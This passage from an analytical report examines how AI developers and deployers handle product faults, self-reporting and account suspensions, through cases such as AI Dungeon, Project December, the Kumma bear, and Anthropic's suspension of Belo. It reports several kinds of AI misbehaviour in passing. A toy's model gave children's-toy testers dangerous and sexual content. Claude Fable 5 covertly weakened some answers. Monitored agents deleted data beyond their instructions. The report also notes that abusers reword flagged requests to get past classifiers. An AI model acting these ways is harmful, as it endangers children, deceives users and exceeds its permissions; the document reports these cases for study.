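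A developer can ease this conflict by raising only the cost of concealment. If M doubles and L stays at $2 million, the threshold rises to 0.8. The developer could then treat reports somewhat more harshly than before and still receive them, which would give deployers a reason both to test and to report. But most developers have no heavier penalty than ending access, which limits how far they can raise M. If L and M were both $2 million, so that concealment cost no more than reporting, the threshold would be only 0.4.

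Klein and colleagues explain why a threat to end the relationship can work without a lawsuit. A partner won't cheat if the future business it would lose is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. One of their examples is Tastee-Freez, a soft ice cream chain whose franchisees had to buy all their equipment except a patented feeder, which the company rented to them for a dollar a month. A franchisee that lost the feeder was left with machines that had little resale value, so franchisees had a strong reason to maintain quality. An API deployer that could lose access to the model is in much the same position.

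The threat is stronger when the developer has repeated chances to discover a concealed fault. If the chance of discovery is 20% each quarter, it is about 59% over a year. With the original losses, the deployer is then better off reporting the fault, even if the developer is certain to cut off access in response. This assumes that the fault stays in the product all year, so the effect would be weaker if the deployer quietly repaired it sooner.

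The threat also weakens when a relationship is about to end. Klein and colleagues note that if both sides know which period is the last, neither has future business to protect during that period. A deployer that has decided to change models next month has little reason to report a failure to its current developer, unless it still wants a good reputation with other suppliers.

Reputation should also restrain the developer. Klein and colleagues argue that a franchisor that terminates a franchisee without cause usually harms itself, because the remaining franchisees lose their incentive to maintain quality and new ones are harder to recruit. By the same logic, a developer known for cutting off honest customers would receive fewer reports. But reputation only works this way if other deployers learn what happened and why, which OpenAI's ban on publicity makes difficult. Most deployers have to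 guess s, and a cautious company that guesses too high will keep quiet even if the developer would have been lenient.

### Who invests in safety

Some deployers would invest in safety without any threat from the developer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled one developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers wrong legal advice about cancellations. Competition generally led the firms to spend more on safety than would have maximised the industry's total profit. The developer could spend too little because it didn't receive the full value of its safety work.

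The order of events in the model helps to explain this. The developer pays for its safety work before it negotiates fees, so deployers can capture part of the return through bargaining, which is a kind of hold-up against the developer. Deployers invest in safety only after they have agreed the fees, so Tsoy's model leaves out the danger that a developer will exploit a deployer that has already invested.

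Tsoy's main model assumes that only the deployers pay for accidents, and it covers lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. It suggests that a threat of termination matters least where a failure would drive away the deployer's own customers, and more when the victims are strangers, such as people defrauded by a criminal using the deployer's product. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to argue that a party with no exposure to a loss will spend too little on preventing it. It adds that contracts divide losses between the deployer and the model's provider but allocate nothing to the person harmed. If the toy maker paid for none of the harm, H0 and H1 would both be zero, its threshold would fall to 0.3, and fear of discovery would be its only financial reason to report.

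Pressure on deployers can also lead the developer to do less safety work. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a developer that makes a general-purpose model somewhat safe and a specialist firm that then makes its own version safer. They found that a weak minimum standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe.

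Their equations give this result with hypothetical numbers. Each unit of safety brings in $4, which the two sides split equally, and each side's cost in dollars is the square of the units it adds. With no rule, each side adds one unit, for a total of 2, and the developer makes $3. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist to bring total safety to 1.8. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 1.8 units, and does so because it still makes 36 cents. The developer then makes $3.60 instead of $3, so it stops investing, and total safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

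A usage policy backed by termination resembles that rule because it sets a minimum standard for the deployer alone. OpenAI's standard agreement, for example, doesn't guarantee that OpenAI will correct defects in return. The comparison is imperfect because Laufer and colleagues found the problem with weak standards, and a developer that writes its own policy can set a strict one. Tsoy's model doesn't reproduce the effect, which Tsoy attributes partly to the earlier model's simplified cost function and lack of competition between deployers. Laufer and colleagues found that suitable standards for both sides could raise safety and leave both better off, because each side can then rely on the other to do its share.

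### Where a deployer can report

A deployer that decides to report a failure may not be able to do so anonymously. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and consulted 49 experts. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Anonymity would bring s close to zero, but it is hard to write a useful report about a deployer's product without revealing who the deployer is. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user accessed the model. For a talking bear with its own app, those details might identify the toy maker.

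Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when several models could have the same flaw. A toy maker that risks its access by reporting a flaw to one developer may therefore not protect children whose toys run on a competitor's model.

Longpre and colleagues' tool, FLARE-AI, lets a reporter write one report and choose who receives it, including coordinators such as CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles software vulnerabilities. A coordinator can't cut off a deployer's access, so the deployer might be more candid with it. Aviation similarly protects people who report their own errors. But the coordinator would still have to pass the details to the developer to get the flaw fixed, and the deployer would need a promise that the developer wouldn't use those details against the deployer. Longpre and colleagues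 call for legal protection for researchers who report flaws in good faith, but this wouldn't necessarily cover a customer's contract. They don't address flaws that spread from a model to the products built on its API, which they leave to future work.

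## When the developer demands a fix: AI Dungeon, Project December and FoloToy

Three of OpenAI's disputes with deployers are documented well enough to compare with these incentives. In 2021 OpenAI pressed the makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, and Project December, a chatbot site, to change their products. In 2025 it suspended FoloToy, the company behind the Kumma bear. OpenAI has rewritten its contract since 2021, so the two older disputes are evidence of how the company and its customers behaved, but not of how the current clauses work.

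### AI Dungeon adds a filter

Latitude, a Utah startup, launched AI Dungeon in December 2019. A player typed what a character did or said, and a language model wrote what happened next. In the summer of 2020, OpenAI gave Latitude early access to a more powerful version of its technology and promoted the game as an example of what the technology could do, according to the Wired article *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021).

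Some players used AI Dungeon to write sexual stories about children. Accounts differ on which company raised this first. In *OpenAI and Filters*, a 2023 page on the game's help site, Latitude wrote that it learned of the stories in early 2021 and started talks with OpenAI, then its only supplier of language models. Utah Business reported that Latitude acted after OpenAI's team shared its concerns. The part of Simonite's article reproduced by the AI Incident Database also mentions a warning from OpenAI, and adds that Latitude's staff had already banned some players. Latitude may have opened the talks and then received the warning, which would make both accounts true. In that case, Latitude reported the problem itself, and OpenAI responded with a demand backed by the threat of lost access.

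OpenAI changed its content policy to forbid depictions of the sexual exploitation of children. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Wired that some content decisions are difficult, "but not this one". Latitude agreed with the rule but objected to the method and the time allowed. Latitude said it could either build its own filter "in a very short time frame" or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. It didn't say how many days it had, but wrote that "the risk of getting shut down was real".

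Latitude built its own filter and began testing it on 26 April 2021 without telling players, according to Utah Business. It published an explanation the next day. In the passage ActuIA quotes, Latitude said it had zero tolerance for sexual content involving minors but would still allow sexual content between consenting adults, as well as violence and vulgarity.

The filter made many mistakes. TechSpot reported that it would block harmless sentences such as "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". An algorithm also banned players, some of them wrongly. Latitude wrote that it needed people to read players' stories to remain compliant with OpenAI, and players objected that this invaded their privacy. Latitude stopped the manual checks in August 2021.

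Players also found part of the cause. Latitude had fine-tuned OpenAI's model, training it further on text Latitude chose, and that text contained unsafe material. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model. It later concluded that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data too, though the only source for this claim is Latitude itself. The game could therefore produce forbidden text that a player hadn't asked for, and Latitude banned some players for text they hadn't written.

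A short deadline is easy to defend for this kind of material, and a filter was probably the only thing Latitude could build quickly. But filtering text doesn't reveal why the model generates it. Latitude could inspect its own training text, but only OpenAI could inspect the base model's training data. If the two companies had shared their findings before the bans began, they might have learned that the model had generated some of the offending passages. Latitude could also have blocked the text for a few weeks without banning anybody.

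In mid-August 2021, more than three months after the first filter, Latitude announced a new approach that it had agreed with OpenAI (quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*). When a player's request set off OpenAI's filter, the game would no longer block the player but would answer with Latitude's own models. This is the clearest example of joint work in the three cases. It reduced wrong flags by moving the doubtful requests to models that OpenAI didn't run. Latitude's ban on sexual content involving minors still applied to those requests, but Latitude alone now enforced it.

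The case gives deployers mixed evidence about how OpenAI would treat a self-report. OpenAI didn't cut Latitude off, and it later accepted a less restrictive solution. But Latitude felt that it had nearly lost its product. It changed its main supplier and rebuilt the game so that it no longer depended on any single supplier, the precaution that Klein and colleagues expect from a firm that fears hold-up.

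### Project December refuses

Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, ran the website Project December by himself. Visitors chatted with artificial personalities, including a friendly one named Samantha, or created their own by writing a short description and one sample line of speech. The site used OpenAI's GPT-3 and the older GPT-2, which Rohrer could run without OpenAI's permission. In 2021 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that a man had used it to simulate his dead fiancée.

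According to Futurism, Rohrer had asked OpenAI for more capacity, and OpenAI raised its concerns a few days after the Chronicle's article. It told him to either dilute the project to prevent possible misuse or shut it down. NDTV reported that OpenAI also asked him to add an automated monitoring tool and that he refused.

Rohrer explained his refusal in a CodeNewbie podcast interview published while the dispute was still open. He had received a warning that he "pretty much needed to halt operations", and he understood OpenAI to want him to record all conversations and flag some of them. He considered this a gross violation of his users' privacy. He said OpenAI worried that someone might ask the chatbot for advice and follow it. The company's examples included a depressed user whom the chatbot encouraged to commit suicide and a user who asked how to vote. Rohrer found the voting example silly.

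On 1 September 2021, Rohrer wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had emailed him Samantha's "death sentence". He had already connected the site to GPT-2 and to GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI. Futurism reported that the site ran on weaker models before he closed Samantha.

OpenAI's demand had some merit. People who talk to a simulation of someone they have lost may well be vulnerable, and without monitoring, a site's operator can't tell when a conversation turns dangerous. The Next Web (2021) went further in OpenAI's defence and dismissed the project as "snake oil". But Rohrer didn't think his product had a fault, so the two sides had no agreed problem to fix together. The threat of losing GPT-3 didn't change his mind, partly because he could use other models. Once he moved to them, OpenAI couldn't monitor the conversations or impose conditions on them.

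Rohrer also said that he had been able to do innovative work only by "flying under OpenAI's radar". The reporting model predicts this behaviour from a deployer that expects to lose access once the developer notices it. His request for more capacity seems to have helped draw OpenAI's attention to him, although the Chronicle's article would probably have done so anyway. Another small deployer could conclude that it is safer not to contact OpenAI at all.

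### What PIRG found in the Kumma bear

Four years later, an outside group exposed the failure. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys to test for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the US PIRG Education Fund, the research arm of the consumer group Public Interest Research Group (PIRG). One toy couldn't stay online long enough to test. The other three were Kumma, a $99 bear with no stated age range; Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket for ages 3 to 12; and Miko 3, a small robot for ages 5 to 10.

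The researchers asked each toy about dangerous household objects and about sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also looked at privacy, parental controls and features that might make a toy hard to stop playing with. Because the toys didn't always give the same answer to the same question, Murray and colleagues present the results as a sample, which doesn't show how often a child would hear such things.

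Kumma came with GPT-4o as its default model, but its owner could choose another on a web page. The results differed by model:

| Model in the bear | What the bear did in PIRG's tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI), the default | Told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags; discussed sexual fetishes in detail in long conversations and introduced explicit topics of its own |
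| Mistral Large (Mistral, a French developer) | Explained in four steps how to light a match |

News reports often conflate these findings, and the OECD's incident entry links the match-lighting instructions to the GPT-4o bear. According to PIRG, those instructions came from a competitor's model, which OpenAI couldn't switch off. The bear gave them to adult researchers, and PIRG's tests don't show that any child heard them.

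The other two toys did better. Miko 3 told the researchers where to find matches and plastic bags, while Curio's toy, Grok, told them only about the bags. Both usually avoided mature subjects. Grok probably also relied at least partly on OpenAI's models, since Curio's privacy terms list OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. This suggests much of Kumma's problem came from what FoloToy had built, or failed to build, around the model. For instance, Kumma had no setting for the child's age.

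But the model also contributed. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer, and Kumma gave its worst answers in long conversations. Miko 3 retained almost nothing between prompts, which made it a duller companion but made its conversations less likely to drift. A toy maker that knew about this weakness could have shortened the bear's memory, and OpenAI could have looked for long conversations about sex coming from a toy company's account. Murray and colleagues don't mention either company doing so before the tests.

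### From publication to the return to sale

Before publishing, PIRG had asked OpenAI for its position on toys that use OpenAI's models. OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require deployers to keep minors safe, and said it gives deployers some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. It also confirmed that nobody under 13 may use any of its models.

PIRG's report came out on 13 November 2025. The next day PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). Michigan Public (2025) carried an NPR report that dated the suspension a few days later, probably because that was when OpenAI confirmed it to NPR.

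FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma. It then suspended sales of all its products and announced a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit", Landymore reported in the Futurism article *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*.

Fox News reported that the halt lasted about a week. On a Monday, probably 24 November, FoloToy announced that it was selling its toys again after a "full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules" (Landymore, *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*). Landymore also found that the web page where owners choose Kumma's model now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month.

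The evidence doesn't fully support that article's headline. Neither company answered Landymore's question about whether OpenAI had officially restored access, and it wasn't clear which model the bear used by default. According to *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, an AFP report published by eNCA, FoloToy's website named a different supplier, Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The two reports could both be right if Coze supplied the default model and GPT-5.1 was an option. Even a working GPT-5.1 option wouldn't prove that OpenAI had reopened FoloToy's account, because Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models on its own servers. Still, OpenAI most likely lifted the suspension within about two weeks.

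### What is known of the repair

*Building AI Toys for Families*, a statement FoloToy published in December 2025, described the company's audit as internal and listed the results in general terms. The company said it had strengthened its rules on age-appropriate content, tightened the limits on topics and added safeguards on its own servers that owners can't change. It didn't publish the conversations it had tested or the number of failures. It called the pause in sales "a choice" and didn't mention OpenAI's suspension.

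OpenAI published even less. In its fullest statement, in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI cites its ban on using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, an Ars Technica report from December, says the terms of the suspension remained undisclosed. If OpenAI's standard agreement applied, OpenAI had to verify the fix before it was obliged to help restore access. There is no public evidence of how it did so, or whether its engineers and FoloToy's ever looked at a failed conversation together.

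OpenAI's rules also made it hard to tell what fix would be enough. Better filters could fix the problem if the violation was the sexual content, but they couldn't make a talking bear for small children acceptable if nobody under 13 may use OpenAI's models. OpenAI apparently restored access, which suggests it saw the sexual content as the violation, but another toy maker can't rely on that without seeing the terms.

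PIRG then tested the repaired bear, which neither company had done in public. In December 2025 it reported that Kumma had stopped explaining how to light matches and discussing kinks. Combs (2025) reported that PIRG attributed the changes to FoloToy's internal audit, and FoloToy cited PIRG's verdict that the bear was "better behaved" as outside confirmation of its work. The retest is good evidence that the bear improved, since PIRG had no reason to flatter the company, but it can't show which change was responsible. Landymore thought that most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, whereas FoloToy credited rules that apply whatever model the bear uses. If Landymore is right, most of the improvement came from work OpenAI had already done on its newer model for other reasons, and FoloToy only had to switch models.

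### The same failure in other toys

PIRG's next round of tests suggests that other toymakers hadn't learned from Kumma. The Alilo Smart AI bunny, an $84.99 toy for children aged three and over, was claimed to run on GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model that Kumma had used. Futurism reported that the bunny would define "kink" and brought up other sexual subjects unprompted. OpenAI said that it was investigating Alilo. Particle's *Expanded Tests Find AI Toys Deliver Sexual Content, Dangerous Instructions*, an automated news summary, also reports that a plush toy called Miiloo gave detailed instructions on knives and matches. It lists another FoloToy product, the Sunflower Warmie, among the toys tested in December, but doesn't attribute a particular failure to it.

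OpenAI had suspended FoloToy in the month between the two reports, but Alilo's bunny was still on sale with much the same fault. The suspension could contain the problem only in FoloToy's toys. To protect children with other toys, OpenAI would have had to find its other toy makers and check their products, or warn them all about long conversations.

Finding them may be difficult. In March 2026 PIRG reported on more than 20 children's toys that used models meant for adults, including OpenAI's. According to da Costa, in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG's researchers built a teddy-bear chatbot in 15 minutes, and the major AI companies asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Landymore, in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, reported PIRG's conclusion that the developers do little to police what their customers build. If a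 developer doesn't ask what a customer is making, it has to infer this from the customer's API traffic.

US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked FoloToy, Mattel and four other toy makers what safeguards they had. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, reported that 100 experts and organisations then urged the companies to publish their answers. Published answers would also help other toy makers, because FoloToy's statement is too general for an engineer to follow.

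### Did the suspension cause the repair?

| | AI Dungeon | Project December | FoloToy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the problem | Latitude or OpenAI (accounts differ) | OpenAI | PIRG |
| What OpenAI asked for | A filter against sexual content involving minors | Monitoring and a diluted product | Not published |
| Access to OpenAI's models | Continued | Ended | Suspended, then apparently restored |
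| What the deployer did | Added a filter, then negotiated a milder one | Refused | Halted sales, audited itself and changed the product |
| Other models it used | Its own, later another main supplier | GPT-2 and GPT-J | Mistral, later Coze |

The timing is the first reason to think the suspension prompted FoloToy's response. OpenAI acted within about a day, and around the same time FoloToy went from withdrawing one bear to withdrawing everything it sold. That makes sense if the company had just lost the default model in its best-known toy a few weeks before Christmas. The suspension would also explain the hurry. FoloToy needed to show OpenAI some improvement quickly, and GPT-5.1 appeared in its list of models about when its sales resumed. Bad press can fade without the company doing anything, but the bear could not talk again until someone reconnected it to a model.

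The case that publicity prompted FoloToy to act is stronger. FoloToy promised to withdraw Kumma because of PIRG's findings, and its later statement gives the same reason. By December it had also stopped the bear from giving match-lighting instructions, which had come from Mistral's model and so were unaffected by OpenAI's suspension. Parents and shops would care about those instructions whichever company's model produced them. FoloToy's reference to Coze indicates that it could have resumed sales with another supplier, so losing OpenAI's models need not have kept it off the market for long. OpenAI itself acted only after PIRG had published, even though it said it was monitoring its customers.

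The suspension may still have made the repair faster and broader. A company trying to win back OpenAI's approval might well fix every fault in the report, including the one that belonged to Mistral. FoloToy may also have known about the suspension before it made its first promise. But bad publicity alone would probably have forced some repair, and without PIRG's report there would probably have been no suspension or audit.

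In the case of AI Dungeon, by contrast, public anger can't have caused the fix. Latitude switched on its filter on 26 April 2021, before its players protested and before Wired's article of 7 May. Latitude already disapproved of the content and had banned some players for it, but by its own account it released such a crude filter so soon because of OpenAI's deadline. The public pressure came afterwards and was in the opposite direction, for fewer mistakes and more privacy. A private threat can evidently get a quick response from a dependent deployer if the developer knows about the failure.

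OpenAI either didn't know about the problem with FoloToy or hadn't acted on what it knew. Its statement to Fox Business that "we monitor and enforce" its rules doesn't show which. PIRG needed only a $99 bear and some long conversations to find the problem. Testers like these make it riskier for a toy maker to stay silent about a fault, because they make discovery much more likely than OpenAI's own monitoring would suggest. They also reveal the fault to parents and OpenAI at the same time, so the toy maker has no time to arrange a quiet repair with its supplier.

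The size of the deployer may also matter. Latitude, an early customer that OpenAI had advertised, negotiated a solution. Rohrer worked alone and lost access. FoloToy, a small company in Singapore, lost access and had to make its repairs afterwards. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of size from that of the seriousness of the content or the deployer's willingness to comply. But Mattel, the maker of Barbie, announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, and Landymore asked whether OpenAI would cut off a company of that size if one of its toys failed in the same way. OpenAI would have more to lose from doing so, and Mattel could insist on a chance to fix the toy first.

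## Automated suspension: the Belo case and blocking single users

OpenAI suspended FoloToy after a consumer group published what the Kumma bear said, so FoloToy knew roughly what it had to fix. When a suspension begins with a classifier instead, the customer may learn only that it has lost access. This happened in April 2026 to Belo, an Argentine company whose app handles international transfers, currency exchange and prepaid cards.

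### Anthropic cuts off Belo

Belo's staff used Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in their own work. Anthropic cut off more than 60 of their accounts at once, and Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X that Anthropic had given no explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reproduces his post, dated Friday 17 April. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* dates the suspension to 18 April. Mint is an Indian newspaper, so time zones probably explain the difference.

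Financial Express' *Claude ‘takes down’ fintech startup as Anthropic suspends over 60 accounts* printed the whole suspension notice. Anthropic said its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that violated its usage policy, its team had reviewed them, and it had therefore revoked Belo's access. Anthropic didn't name the rule, the employee or the date of the activity in the notice. To appeal, Belo had to fill out a Google Form.

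The staff lost their past conversations and the connections they had built between Claude and other tools. Belo also had Gemini, Google's assistant, but Molina said switching would mean leaving those histories and processes behind. None of these reports suggests that the app stopped working for Belo's customers.

Anthropic restored access after more than 15 hours. According to Mint, Anthropic said by email that it had investigated the appeal, and it apologised for the inconvenience. Molina credited his posts on X. Tom's Hardware couldn't tell whether Anthropic had acted of its own accord or because of the bad press.

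The cause is still unknown. Molina wrote that it was "apparently" a false positive (quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*), but he had no information beyond the email. The apology suggests Anthropic decided it shouldn't have cut off the whole company. But one employee may have broken a rule, or somebody may have used a stolen password, and Anthropic may have concluded that 60 people shouldn't lose their accounts over it. If the classifier was wrong, the people who reviewed its findings missed the error too.

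Another company seems to have had a similar experience the following Monday. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* (alpinisme, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum Hacker News, describes how Anthropic suspended all 110 Claude users at an agricultural technology firm. Each person received an email that looked like an individual ban, and the firm's administrators had no warning. A day and a half later, nobody had answered their appeal. The firm's separate API account kept working, and Anthropic billed the firm for it, but the administrators couldn't log in to see how much it was being used. The story is unconfirmed, but if it is accurate, a deployer's product could keep running while the people responsible for it are unable to monitor its API usage.

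### Looking for a fault without a reason

A company that wants to fix a violation first has to find the user, prompt or feature responsible. At a payments company like Belo, an employee might have asked for something forbidden, and the company would need to speak to them. If a fraud specialist asked how criminals launder money, the company would need to explain that to Anthropic. If an automated process passed on a customer's abusive message, the company would need to filter such messages, and if an outsider got hold of a password, it would need to change the password. A company that can't tell which of these happened has to guess or do all four.

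If 60 employees each send Claude 20 requests a day, the company has 6,000 requests to check for a five-day week. If the notice specified the account and the day, the company would have to check about 20. In Belo's case, staff also couldn't review the evidence, because the suspension locked them out of their past conversations.

An unexplained notice also weakens the appeal. The company can say it is a legitimate business, but it can't explain an innocent request, or admit to a bad one and describe what it has changed. alpinisme wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites, both ordinary subjects in farming, had caused the ban. Staff who have to guess may start avoiding harmless subjects while the real cause continues.

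Some of OpenAI's customers have the same complaint. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user of its coding tool Codex described building a feature that exported account records from the user's own system. About a day later, OpenAI sent a warning for cyber abuse. It rejected the user's appeal without identifying the prompt or the section of the policy involved. A later reply, apparently from OpenAI, called the request for clearer information "useful feedback" but gave no timeline. Only the user's side is public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the warning was justified.

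By November 2026, Anthropic had a clearer appeals process for organisations. According to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* page, users whose company is on hold see a notice when they log in and can click a button to request a review. Banned users can also export their data, although Anthropic may restrict what they get, depending on the violation. These options would have helped with two of Molina's complaints. But the page includes no commitment to give a reason for the hold. Anthropic also bases warnings to API customers on violations across the entire API account, so a deployer with thousands of users may learn only that the total is too high.

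### The case for saying little

Developers have a reason to be vague. An abuser who knows which request set off a classifier can reword it until it gets through and then share the wording.

Anthropic made a version of this argument in June 2026, about filters on individual requests. Claude Fable 5 had been giving deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. It said that visible safeguards "can be probed" and are easier to work around, so it would have to accept more false positives for a while to keep them robust (quoted in the Hacker News thread *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after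 backlash*).

That harms innocent customers. Even so, Anthropic decided to explain the refusals by giving API customers a reason for every flagged request, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

The argument for secrecy seems weaker for suspensions than for refusals. An abuser can test a filter again within seconds of a refusal, but needs a new account to try again after a suspension. An employee who broke the rules already knows what they asked, so a notice to the administrator would mainly inform the employer. A developer could tell the administrator the account, the time and the general category of violation without revealing which words triggered the suspension or how many requests it tolerates. It might still withhold these details from a company it suspects is a front, though it can't always tell which companies are.

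OpenAI already sends notices of roughly this kind for a different problem. Its *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) is misreading its instructions, for example by deleting data it should have left alone. The alert gives the deployer a request ID and a category such as "potentially unintended data access". It contains no transcript, so the deployer must look up the event in its own records. Customers with zero data retention get the ID without the description. OpenAI risks less by giving details here because it suspects the agent rather than the customer, but Belo would have known where to look if it had received the same few fields.

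### One abusive user among 10,000

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated suspension for API models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for their ability to assist cyberattacks. Classifiers check a deployer's traffic for suspicious activity. If that activity exceeds a threshold, which the guide doesn't quantify, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access while it reviews the activity. The deployer's requests then return an error with the code `cyber_policy`, which identifies the subject of the suspension. Belo's notice didn't identify the subject.

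Customers with zero data retention can also receive this error for a single suspicious request, sometimes partway through an answer, so they may find the prompt that caused it more easily than other customers if they keep their own logs. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks may flag legitimate security work. A deployer that thinks it has lost access by mistake can ask support to restore it before a "7-day period" ends.

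Who loses access depends largely on whether the deployer sends safety identifiers. If it does, OpenAI may block only the person concerned instead of the whole organisation, after human review and warnings.

In a hypothetical case, a coding assistant has 10,000 users, one of whom uses it to plan break-ins. Each user sends about 20 requests a day and pays the equivalent of 10 cents a day. The block lasts seven days.

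| | Without identifiers | With identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Users who lose access | 10,000 | 1 |
| Days of use lost | 70,000 | 7 |
| Revenue lost | $7,000 | $0.70 |
| Requests to search for each day of suspicious activity | 200,000 | about 20 |

The last row matters most for repair because the deployer can read one person's requests, decide whether that user is an attacker or a security student, and check whether its own product made the abuse easier.

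Identifiers also help OpenAI to recognise its own mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flags one request in 100,000, this product will produce about 14 false flags a week. Without identifiers, these could easily look like the work of one persistent attacker, when in fact each flag came from a different person.

To get these benefits, the deployer has to send the codes each time, because they don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs or from one session to the next. OpenAI advises deployers to require a login, which makes it harder for a blocked user to return, and says requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. For people who haven't logged in, it accepts a session code. A talking toy has no login, but its maker could give each toy a random code so that OpenAI could block one toy and leave the others working.

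The deployer must also be able to match the code in a warning to a user. In an older forum thread, *API Policy Violation Warning*, one developer reported already sending user codes, but the code in OpenAI's email matched none of them. According to OpenAI's current guide, deployers can route notices about a particular identifier to their own investigation or support staff. This should work if the codes match.

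Blocking one user doesn't help when the product is at fault. If a toy bear gives dangerous advice to any child who talks to it for long enough, each conversation involves a different user who has done nothing wrong. OpenAI also warns that the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations.

Identifiers reduce users' privacy because a code that stays the same lets OpenAI link everything one person asks through a product, including questions that reveal little on their own. OpenAI advises deployers to hash the username or email address, converting it into a string of characters that doesn't show the original. But anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one in the same way and look for a match. A random code that only the deployer can link to a person is safer, although users may still reveal who they are in what they type.

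Identifiers are optional, so a deployer whose users discuss their health or their children might reasonably omit the identifiers and accept the risk of a wider block.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans. The table combines figures from *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), last updated in July, the January 2026 edition, and an earlier version, *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages are calculated from the rounded counts.

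| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2025 there were fewer bans, 690,000, and 35,000 appeals, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

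Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods in the table, and the success rate of appeals roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become better at finding them. The share of all bans that were mistaken is probably lower than the 10.6% of appeals that succeeded, because people who did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal, and higher than the roughly 0.4% of all bans that Anthropic overturned, because some people with a good case never appeal.

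The number of bans helps to explain why the notices are impersonal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts and received about 2,200 appeals a day, so it can't write a careful letter to each banned user. It could more easily write to companies with dozens of paid accounts, which must be a small fraction of the total.

The figures don't show how small, because they don't separate consumers from businesses. They also don't show whether a company like Belo counts as one ban or as 60. Counting banned "organisations" wouldn't identify the businesses either, because Anthropic's software also uses that word for individual customers. *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file* describes the ban of a single subscriber, whose error message read "This organization has been disabled."

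Many of the bans may have nothing to do with dangerous use, since Anthropic's total includes breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported in October that users said they had lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. Deployers can't tell from Anthropic's numbers how often it suspends a business by mistake or how long it takes to restore access. They have to rely on stories like Belo's, which people hear about mostly when the customer complains in public.

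## When the deployer changes hands: Windsurf and Cursor

Anthropic suspended Belo because it thought someone at the company had broken its rules. A deployer can also lose access because of who owns it, or who might soon own it, even if nobody has found a fault in its product. This happened to Windsurf and nearly happened to Cursor. Both are tools for writing and editing software with AI models, and both offer models from several developers, including some that sell their own coding tools.

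### Anthropic cuts Windsurf's supply

In early June 2025, Windsurf announced that Anthropic was withdrawing nearly all the capacity it supplied directly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a "Thinking" version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf had received less than a week's notice and said it had always been willing to pay. Cognition bought Windsurf the following month, so the announcement is now online as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025).

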